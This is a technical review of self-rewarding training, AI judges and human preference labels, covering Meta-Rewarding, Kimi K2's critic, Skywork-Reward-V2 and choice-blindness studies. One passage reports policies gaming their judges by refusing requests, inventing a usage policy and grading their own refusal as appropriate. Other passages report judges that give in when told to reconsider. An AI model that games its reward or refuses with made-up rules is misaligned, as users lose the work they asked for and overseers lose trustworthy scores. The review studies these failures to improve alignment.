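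The process also relied on sources other than the model. It started with human data, and the researchers used Claude 2 to compare successive versions of the model and decide when to stop training.

### Why the gains level off

According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), self-rewarding training stalls because it teaches the model to answer but not to judge. The paper gives the model, which already writes and grades answers, a third role as meta-judge. The model grades an answer 11 times, compares those gradings with one another, and is trained to write gradings like those it preferred. The paper reports four rounds of training on Llama 3 8B, with and without the meta-judge. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

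| Round | Self-rewarding only | With the meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

In the fourth and last round, ordinary self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points, while the version with the meta-judge gained 4.0. This fits the explanation, but the model trained on its judge's gradings only in the first two rounds, so it is odd that the biggest difference appeared in the fourth.

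Both versions needed a rule to stop answers from growing longer every round. The rule treats scores near the top as equal and picks the shortest of those answers. If scores range from 2.6 to 4.6 and the tolerance is a tenth of the range, it picks the shortest answer scoring at least 4.4. Among answers with scores near the bottom, it rejects the longest. Average length then stayed close to 2,000 characters. The meta-judge also favoured long gradings, so adding another layer of judging had reproduced the bias. The researchers had to filter out long gradings too, and could do so only because they knew to look for the bias.

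### When the judge gets worse

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) explains the early gains mathematically. A single round can easily fail if the starting model is poor, but the result depends less on that model with each further round. In the early rounds, the model is rewarding its own high-confidence outputs rather than fitting an external preference. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning what people want.

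Self-rewarding can also make a model worse, as Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They measured answer quality as GPT-5's average score for a model's answers, and fidelity as how closely the model's own verdicts on those answers matched GPT-5's. On a safety task, three rounds of self-rewarding raised the answer quality of Llama 3.1 8B from 89.9% to 92.2%, but lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B from 88.6% to 45.4%. The two models had started with similar answer quality, but the smaller one was a worse judge, with a fidelity of 71.8% against the larger one's 84.8%.

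To see how much the judge's errors mattered, the researchers reversed some of the 8B model's correct verdicts at random. Over three rounds, quality still rose by 0.3 points with 5% reversed, but fell by 13.3 points with 15% reversed. They then repeated the experiment with a judge that stayed frozen while the policy changed. The first update was the same in both cases. After that, quality fell by another 12.8 points in the self-judging loop and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge.

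Random errors mostly cancel out in a dataset labelled once, but they can do lasting damage when a model repeatedly trains on its own labels. The model uses the same weights to answer and to judge, so bad labels can make it a worse judge for the next round. The experiment measures the judge against another AI model, GPT-5, so it would miss any bias the two share. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that self-training can also make a model worse through the dynamics of optimisation alone, even when the reward is not misaligned.

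Freezing the judge slows the drift but also keeps the judge from improving. Zhu and colleagues instead estimate which changes to the weights would alter the model's verdicts and halve that part of every update. This left the 3B model at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, though still below where it started, and lowered the stronger models' results by only 0.2–0.3 points. *Reward Engine* (2026) allows repairs to the reward but freezes it while it is in use. It tests the reward against counterexamples and rechecks the old cases after each repair.

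Another option is to keep adding outside data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that a language model retrained only on its own outputs eventually converges on a single outcome. Mixing in real data prevents this if the synthetic share stays below a task-dependent limit. That result concerns imitating outputs rather than learning from preference labels, but the review says drift in self-made labels also tends to grow with each round.

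### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, used self-judging in Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters released in July 2025. A program can check K2's answers in mathematics and code. Writing a research report is usually seen as a task without such a check, according to Moonshot's site. K2 judges its own answers on such tasks, and Moonshot calls the model in this role the critic.

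Moonshot first trains K2 to judge answers using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs and ranks them using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics forbid two specific tricks, opening with a compliment and explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team writes the third kind for particular types of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own priors, which leaves it much the same discretion as a judge applying a constitution.

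Checkable tasks are meant to keep the critic calibrated. While K2 trains on them, its attempts and their results continually update the critic. Moonshot does not give the exact training rule, but it might work like this. K2 writes two solutions to an equation, and a program finds that only the second is right. This gives a preference label without anyone having to judge the solutions. If the critic had preferred the first solution, perhaps because it looked tidier, the update would correct that preference. Moonshot hopes this also makes the critic better at judging essays and advice.

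Moonshot admits that the critic may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous, because the rules penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and the rubrics reward a single, clear answer. K2 may therefore overstate its certainty. The bias comes from the written criteria, so making the critic apply them more faithfully would not remove it.

### Five rounds of a slight preference

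Moonshot does not say how strong this bias is, but invented numbers can show how a small one could compound. Assume that half of a model's answers are confident and half are hedged, and that people like both equally. The judge gives confident answers a log-odds bonus of 0.05, so it picks them in 51.2% of pairs. Assume also that:

- there are enough labels for the reward to match the judge's bonus exactly;
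- each round trains the policy to its optimum, with β at 0.1 and the penalty measured from the previous round's model;
- training on its own verdicts makes the judge's bonus half as large again every round.

In the first round, the odds of a confident answer rise by a factor of exp(0.05/0.1), or 1.65. The table gives the share of confident answers after each round, with a frozen judge for comparison.

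| Round | Frozen judge | Self-judging model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 78% |
| 3 | 82% | 91% |
| 4 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 92% | 99.9% |

By the fifth round, hedged answers have almost disappeared, yet the judge still picks the confident answer in only 56% of pairs, which a developer testing the judge alone might well find acceptable. Freezing the judge has limited benefit because its slight preference for confident answers is applied again every round. If the penalty were measured from the original model instead, the share of confident answers would be 62% with the frozen judge but would still reach 93% with the self-judging model.

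The third assumption is the least certain. Zhu and colleagues showed that a self-judging model's verdicts can get worse from round to round, but they did not measure a preference for confidence. The bonus might grow more slowly than this, or shrink if something outside the loop corrects it.

### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

Moonshot kept the approach for K2's successor and used it more widely. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models, AI judges that write out evaluations of the model's work in chat, coding, search and creating documents and other artifacts. They supplement the checked rewards by assessing qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal, following what Moonshot calls Kimi's internal value criteria. To make the reward harder to exploit, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task. Its description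 of these judges does not cover how often they agree with people or whether checkable tasks are still used to update them.

DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, seems to have closed the loop further in its V4 models. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long*, a secondary account, reports that the same network learns to write and to assess answers through joint reinforcement learning. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, adds that this reduces the need for large-scale human annotation on hard-to-check tasks but still requires evaluation data guided by rubrics. (Kili sells such data, so it has an interest in that last point.)

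The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more open about the failures that a judge can introduce when it assigns rewards. During training, a second judge checks for shortcuts, such as citing unsupported sources or satisfying a criterion only on the surface, and any answer it catches gets no reward. The model's developers also withdraw the affected tasks until they have repaired them. These precautions seem sensible, though they rely on another AI judge to notice the shortcuts.

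### Can people be left out?

The main argument for self-judging is that people can't reliably judge work beyond their own expertise. Yuan and colleagues argue that agents that surpass people will need better feedback than people can give. The problem already exists on a smaller scale. Someone who can't follow a proof has to judge it by how convincing it looks, which leads to systematic label errors.

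This is a strong argument against relying on human labels alone, but a weaker one for relying on the model's own labels. If a model gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false, it will probably also grade that answer as correct. Llama 3.2 3B was a poor judge of its own answers even before self-rewarding training began.

People also have authority that doesn't depend on expertise. A patient may not know whether a diagnosis is right, but does know whether they understood the explanation and whether they wanted to hear the odds. A model can't settle those questions for the patient, however much medical knowledge it has.

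The loop draws on some human data, so the criticism that nothing in it refers to people is too strong if taken literally. Yuan and colleagues started from human rankings, and Moonshot from preference data and rubrics that people wrote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes evaluators whose criteria change during training and makes a similar point about medicine, where records, conversations and written standards keep the reward grounded in people. But human data that enters only at the start can't correct an error that develops later. If a self-judging model starts to overestimate how much people like confident answers, its own verdicts will confirm the error.

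The result therefore depends largely on how well the model understood people's wishes before the loop began. Self-judging could bring out knowledge that the model had but failed to act on, which is roughly how Yuan and colleagues explain their gains, but it would make any misunderstanding more consistent.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

K2's design is a compromise between these positions. If learning to judge mathematics and code also makes a model better at judging essays, training on checkable tasks could help keep all its labels accurate without new human labels.

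K2's results are compatible with this. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 blind votes from users. But users were judging the finished model, so their votes don't measure what updating the critic contributed.

There is better evidence that a model can supply its own standards for some uncheckable work. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), models wrote rubrics for health questions from reference answers they had also produced. For two of the three models, training with these rubrics gave results similar to training with physicians' rubrics. For all three, it gave better results than training with an AI judge that was simply asked whether an answer matched the reference. This suggests that the models could already identify much of what physicians look for, but the study did not test whether they gained that ability from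 training on checkable tasks.

However, some evidence suggests that skills learned from checked rewards do not carry over completely to open-ended questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining checked rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. If the skills carried over completely, the checked rewards should have been enough. Spangher and colleagues found that correctness barely predicted which mathematics answers people accepted, which also suggests that checking teaches a judge only part of what people care about.

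Research reports, Moonshot's own example of an uncheckable task, are particularly hard to judge. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) examined where strong AI judges went wrong on them. In one case, three judges credited a report for its recent citations and concrete benchmark figures, although it had missed all three points under the rubric's most heavily weighted item. In another, Gemini identified that a report's citations might be fictional but still rewarded it for being specific. These are selected failures, so they don't show how common such errors are. In the second case, more practice at finding errors might not have helped, because Gemini had already identified the problem but gave it too little weight.

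A plausible reading is that the ability to find mistakes carries over better than the ability to weigh them against other qualities. Judgments about confidence may be among those that carry over worst. If a program checks only the final answer to an equation, "x = 4" and "I think x = 4, but I'm not sure" earn the same reward. The critic can learn from such a task which solution is right, but not how much doubt an adviser should express.

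The checks can also be wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a separate group of open models, describes tasks whose reference solution and checking program contained the same mistake, so the program accepted the reference and rejected every correct answer. Updating a critic on such a task would teach it to prefer errors. When no model solves a task, the developers now trust it only after an independent check substitutes the expected answer into the original problem.

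A direct test of transfer would train two critics that differ only in whether they are updated on checkable tasks, then compare both with human verdicts on advice, essays and reports. None of the studies above did this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits how much has to transfer by splitting each rubric in two. A program checks criteria with a definite target, such as a date or a multiple-choice letter, and an AI judge handles only those that require an understanding of language, such as whether an answer hedges as much as its reader would want.

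## Skywork-Reward-V2: a small human-verified set guiding 26 million labels

Developers can also keep people involved throughout but have them check only a small share of the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* at Skywork AI, a Chinese company. They gathered 40 million preference pairs that other groups had published and named the collection SynPref-40M. AI models had written at least some of the text in over 99% of the pairs. In July 2025 the team released eight reward models trained on the 26 million pairs that passed its checks.

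### Eight rounds with people

The first stage covered about a million pairs. AI models began by describing each one, including the type of task, whether the choice was a matter of fact or taste, how controversial it was, and how to judge it. Annotators then verified part of an 80,000-pair starting set under a strict protocol, which produced the first gold set. AI judges labelled the rest, which the team called the silver set. The following steps then ran eight times:

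1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, search the unverified pool for similar pairs, and take more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. For each pair found, look up similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them into the judges' prompt as examples, with their human labels.
4. Have several AI models vote repeatedly on the pair, with the two answers in random order, and combine the votes.
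5. Add the new AI labels to the silver set and any new human labels to the gold set.

The number of similar pairs in step 2 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human label:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

For each gold pair, the search therefore retrieves eight similar pairs if the reward model gets it wrong, four if the model is right with 60% confidence, and one if it is right with 90% confidence. The search compares pairs by the prompt and the AI-written description, and ignores the answers. If the reward model wrongly prefers flattering feedback on a poem, the search will find more requests about poems, but their answers may not contain flattery.

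The gold set was probably smaller than the paper's upper limit of 500,000 pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of them authors working unpaid, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. That comes to 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the final 26 million. At the reported cost of 10 to 70 cents each, the set cost less than $85,000.

### A second stage without people

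No person checked the other 39 million pairs individually. The team trained another reward model on the gold set alone, then used it and the best first-stage reward model to check the pairs' existing labels. If the first-stage model's choice differed from the existing label, the AI judges labelled the pair again, with gold examples in the prompt. A pair stayed in the dataset only if its existing label matched the gold reward model's choice and either the first-stage model's or the judges'.

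A pair stays in the dataset if both reward models agree with its recorded label. It also stays if the first-stage model disagrees with the label but the judges and the gold reward model agree with it. If the gold reward model disagrees, the pair is discarded regardless of the other results. Because the gold reward model can rule out any of the tens of millions of labels, any systematic error it learned from the annotators will shape the whole dataset.

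The table compares two of the resulting reward models with two earlier 70-billion-parameter models. The last column shows accuracy on 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots.

| Reward model | Average on seven benchmarks | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 73.8 | 64.2 |
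| Llama 3.1 Nemotron, 70B | 71.6 | 64.2 |

The votes are the better test of validity, because programs or AI models produced most of the other benchmarks' labels. Part of the lead on this test may come from training on similar votes, since the 40 million pairs probably include earlier ones from the same site. But a reward model that the team trained only on 100,000 such votes reached 69.4%, so similar training data is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

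Adding unchecked data did not help. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly less than one trained on the best single dataset. Training on 290,000 checked pairs from an earlier 16-million-pair version of the collection was enough for an 8B model to outperform the best 70B model.

### What the people added

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, using only the first of the eight rounds. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which they say may be within the margin of error. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the judges similar human-labelled examples raised it by 0.9. The paper is unclear about whether all three gains are measured from the same baseline, so the differences between them are approximate.

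A separate test compared three ways of working for the human annotators, all starting from a reward model that scored 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| The AI-written description of the pair as well | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different batch of pairs under each condition. Before the test, reward models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from bare human judgment could easily be chance, but the 3.2-point gain could not. Together, the two tests suggest that unaided people did little better than unaided AI judges, and that most of the benefit came from people working with tools. The early judges apparently had no web search, so the first test doesn't show how much of the 2.3 points came from the person rather than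 the search engine.

A longer comparison covered all eight rounds. In the version without human guidance, AI judges and the current best reward model did all the filtering.

| Labels used after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with their labels flipped | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
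| The same, plus discarded pairs with their labels flipped | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points with filtering alone and 8.5 points with both filtering and flipping. Its real contribution may be larger, because the version without guidance used reward models from the main run, which people had helped to shape.

### What counts as a human label

Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could also consult a long list of chatbots. To save time, an AI model marked answers to many factual questions as correct or incorrect before an annotator read them. Annotators could not leave the decision entirely to AI, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues call the result human annotation because a person made the final judgment.

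The term is reasonable for factual pairs. Running a program shows whether it works, and the team found AI models more reliable than its annotators on mathematics and code. The term is harder to defend for matters of taste, which make up about a quarter of the pairs, because there is nothing to look up and the AI's opinion can replace the annotator's.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly such suggestions influence people. They asked 410 crowdworkers to tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by an AI model. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster, and workers adopted the suggested tags so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. AI models also scored significantly higher when tested against the assisted labels.

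The same thing could happen with preference labels. Suppose annotators working alone would agree with an AI judge on 65% of pairs about tone. If they saw its choice first and adopted it in 40% of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement would rise to 79%. Measured against those gold labels, the judge would look more accurate without having improved. Skywork used several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both as annotators' tools and as judges, so the gold and silver labels may share some errors.

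People had made the gold labels with AI help, so labellers that combined human and AI judgment also had an advantage when the team measured agreement with the gold set. AI judges alone matched 75% of the gold labels on factual pairs and 63% on subjective ones. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%, and AI judges with human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%. For subjective pairs, a developer could have annotators record their own choice before they see any AI verdict, and keep both.

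### Flipping the discarded labels

Filtering with the two reward models removed about 14 million labels. Reliably wrong labels are as informative as correct ones, so the team also tried training on these pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The 8B model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Whether flipping works depends on how many of the rejected labels are wrong. In a sample of flipped pairs, people agreed with the new label 92% of the time. When the team used two of its older reward models to choose the pairs, agreement was only 60%. Under the earlier formula for random errors in closely matched pairs, 14 million flipped labels are equivalent to about 10 million error-free ones at 92% accuracy, but only about 560,000 at 60%. This probably explains why flipping added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it.

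Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, had already found that flipping some human labels could help. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the models' reward gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average gave the rejected answer a higher reward even after training on the opposite label. In one such pair, the labeller had apparently preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of practical advice on studying for a test.

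GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest positive gaps, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. A reward model trained only on the lowest-ranked 20% of pairs did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels on those pairs fixed this. A reward model learned almost nothing from the next 20%, whether or not the labels were flipped, because the two answers in each pair were nearly equal and there was no error to correct.

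Flipping labels can erase real minority preferences, and these results don't measure that loss. If 70% of people prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones, a reward model trained on their choices will score detailed answers higher. If the developer then flips every label that contradicts the reward model, the dataset will show a unanimous preference for detail, even though the 30% made no mistake. The reward gap that fits the data will rise from 0.85 to infinity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss minority preferences, and describe the gain from the discarded pairs as purely empirical.

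A more cautious method is to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and correct it only partly. *PLC-DPO* (2026) does this during training. When a fifth of the labels had been deliberately reversed, its average estimated probability of error was 47% for the reversed labels and 20% for the others. A randomly chosen reversed label scored higher than a randomly chosen untouched one about 73% of the time. These estimates are useful, but a developer who relied on them to flip labels would also flip many correct ones.

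### Sending people to the likely errors

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) divides the labelling between people and AI differently. An AI model first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method keeps the AI labels that the reward model strongly agrees with, since those pairs are probably easy, and automatically flips the labels that the reward model strongly disagrees with. People label the uncertain pairs in between, and the process repeats. On HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort.

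Xu and colleagues' method efficiently finds an AI judge's occasional mistakes, but it can miss a consistent bias. If the judge consistently favors longer answers, the reward model will learn to do the same. Its scores will then match the judge's labels on those pairs, so they will be classed as easy and people will rarely see them. People check a sample of the easy pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch only major misunderstandings. Skywork's search has an advantage here because it starts from pairs where the reward model's preferences differ from people's. Developers using either method would still benefit from reserving some human labels for randomly chosen pairs.

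### Could newer judges work alone?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues say they could not afford to label data on a large scale with the newest reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but they did use some, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, for complex tasks in the final stage. Their failure with fully automatic labelling is therefore mostly evidence about older models.

One result in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper suggests that stronger judges might do better. The combined verdicts of all the AI models used as labellers averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8B reward model. The judges were ahead on the two benchmarks that test correctness, and behind the best Skywork model on the other five. On the Chatbot Arena votes they scored 75.7%, against 77.3% for the 8B reward model. That 1.6-point gap is small compared with the 4.8 to 8.5 points that human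 guidance added to the average benchmark score over all eight rounds.

Later tests of reasoning judges are partly encouraging. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen3 models judged more accurately when they reasoned first, and were about 6% more consistent when researchers introduced biases such as changing the order of the answers. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judging with and without reasoning in Qwen3 models of up to 8B parameters. It found that choosing the better mode for each pair helped less as the models grew, because larger judges were already more accurate without reasoning.

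Both studies tested judges on fixed sets of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also trained chat models against the judges. Instead of people, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some by reasoning first and some by answering directly. The two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree. But chat models trained against the direct judges got rising scores from those judges and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, while those trained against the reasoning judges got very high scores from both.

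The policy got its high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This worked on gpt-oss-120b even though the researchers had added a rule to its prompt to guard against manipulative answers. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which gave the 8B policy a win rate of around 90% over Gemini 2.0 Flash in creative writing, though a person who had asked for a story would have seen at once that the policy hadn't written one.

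None of these studies uses current frontier models as labellers to repeat Skywork's comparison, so it remains open whether such models would still need the gold set. The trick does show that a judge can closely match its standard on ordinary answers and still reward useless ones once a policy has trained against it.

### What a gold set can certify

A gold set is also the usual way to audit an automated labeller. If the labeller agrees with people on a share a of n randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

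1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 400 pairs and 80% agreement, this is 3.9 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

| What the audit should establish | Random pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Agreement of about 80%, to within 4 points | 400 |
| Agreement of about 80%, to within 2 points | 1,500 |
| Agreement of about 80%, to within 1 point | 6,100 |
| A failure rate below about 1%, if the sample has no failures | 300 |
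| A failure rate below about 0.1%, if the sample has no failures | 3,000 |

The last two rows cover rare but serious failures, such as preferring an answer that encourages self-harm. Finding none in 300 pairs does not rule out many such failures among the 26 million labels. If 1% of the labels, or 260,000, had this fault, a sample of 300 would still miss it about one time in twenty.

The size of the full dataset hardly matters, so 400 random pairs describe 26 million labels as well as 26,000. But a developer who wants to divide the results more finely needs a larger sample. About 6% of Skywork's pairs were highly controversial, so a random sample of 400 would contain around 25 of them, and agreement of 80% on those would be uncertain by 16 points. Checking for a length bias also means splitting the sample. If people chose the longer answer in 200 pairs and the shorter one in the other 200,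 a difference in agreement of less than about eight points between the two groups could be chance.

These figures assume random sampling, which developers often skip. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common practice in which experts rate a set of examples chosen for convenience, and the developer relies on the AI judge alone once its agreement with the experts passes some threshold. Developers seldom justify the size of the set. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the pairs for human labelling at random and tuning the judge on separate data.

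Skywork's gold set was not built to audit the labels. Annotators prioritized factual, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The set was also used to select the reward models and provide examples to the judges, so high agreement with it partly reflects this overlap. A random sample from the second stage is a better audit. In that sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filters kept. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so the margin of error is unknown.

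A random gold set can be used to correct an AI judge's results as well as check them. Suppose a judge picks a new chatbot over an old one in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On a random 400 of these, the judge picks the new one 61% of the time and people pick it 54% of the time. The judge overstates the new chatbot's win rate by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 53%. If AI labels are plentiful, this correction makes n human labels as informative as up to n/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. That is up to twice as many labels when ρ² is 0.5, but at most a quarter more when ρ² is 0.2. When ρ² is below 0.2, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends improving the judge or using the human labels alone.

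Any such audit covers only the kinds of answers in its sample. If someone had audited the judges in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment before training, the sample would not have included a refusal citing an invented usage policy, because the model being trained had not yet learned to write one. The developer also has to draw new pairs from the model's answers as it trains and pay people to label them.

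## How reliable the human labels are: choice blindness and covert AI use

A gold set can expose an automated labeller's errors only if its human labels are right. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology to test how firmly people hold the preferences they record. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other and asked people to explain their choice. People caught only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many confidently explained choices they had never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

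### Fifty people and 200 swaps

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for a justification, but on four of those ten pages Wu substituted the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

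Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

AI models sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
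| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

The sample is small. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for missed swaps, but this treats all 200 swaps as independent. All 18 objections came from 11 people, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Some people may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine participants who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed at the time that they had misclicked or that the website was faulty. Wu adds that professional labellers might behave differently, and that their software often keeps both answers on the screen.

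### Was the first choice unreliable?

A participant who missed a swap may still have chosen carefully. Participants chose before Wu swapped the answers, and in ordinary labelling that first choice becomes the label. A person can compare two unfamiliar texts sensibly and then forget which was which. In about a third of the swaps, the justification still matched the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that the choice had some basis.

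The experiment casts more doubt on written justifications, which developers sometimes ask labellers for as a quality check. In a fifth of the swaps, people gave specific reasons for an answer they had rejected less than a minute or so earlier.

The study's better evidence about participants' first choices is that they matched the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If those labels are right about 75% of the time, as estimated earlier, and errors are independent, the participants were right about 62% of the time.

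The most direct test of a label's reliability is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. If each person had a stable preference and recorded it wrongly at the same rate both times, that error rate would be 20% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Some of the other 32% may have been changes from a preference to a tie rather than reversals. Agreement was 73.9% where people had first called an answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. That difference is plausible, but a sample this small could produce it by chance.

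These people judged answers to their own questions, so they were unusually well placed to know what they wanted. Labellers judging answers to strangers' questions might be less consistent.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't record a preference. One person in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer given only because someone asked. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. One person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

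Those examples come from 44 repeated ratings that the researchers selected for differing by at least 15 points, so the examples can't show how common such cases are. A second dataset, in which people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, gives a better indication. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

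This inconsistency may not average out. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. The scale could explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 will necessarily look consistent.

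### AI judges told they had chosen the other answer

AI judges are an obvious replacement for unreliable human labelers, so Wu gave fifteen AI models a version of the swap test. The models came from eight companies, and all are older than today's leading ones. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then congratulated it on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate.

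Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Objecting didn't require much self-knowledge, because the model's choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted the statement significantly more often, while six still objected almost every time.

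In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen but added, "I think you should reconsider." The median model switched 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two.)

A judge that labels each pair in a single query isn't subject to this pressure, so the result doesn't undermine labels made that way. It matters more when people and AI models work together. For example, Skywork's protocol let annotators consult chatbots, and if an annotator mentions a preference, the chatbot may simply repeat it as if it were a second opinion.

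### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then measured how much wrong labels harm reward models. Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs and trained two reward models on the pairs, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu tested both on unaltered labels and recorded their accuracy and average reward margin, another name for the reward gap.

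The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Accuracy barely changed. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Halving the margin is less harmful than it sounds. By the earlier formula for random error, a 60–40 preference loses half its reward gap when 25% of labels are flipped, and a 90–10 preference when 19% are, so dilution alone would produce much of this effect. Dilution doesn't change which answer scores higher, so it doesn't affect accuracy. If every gap shrinks by half, a developer can get the same policy by halving β.

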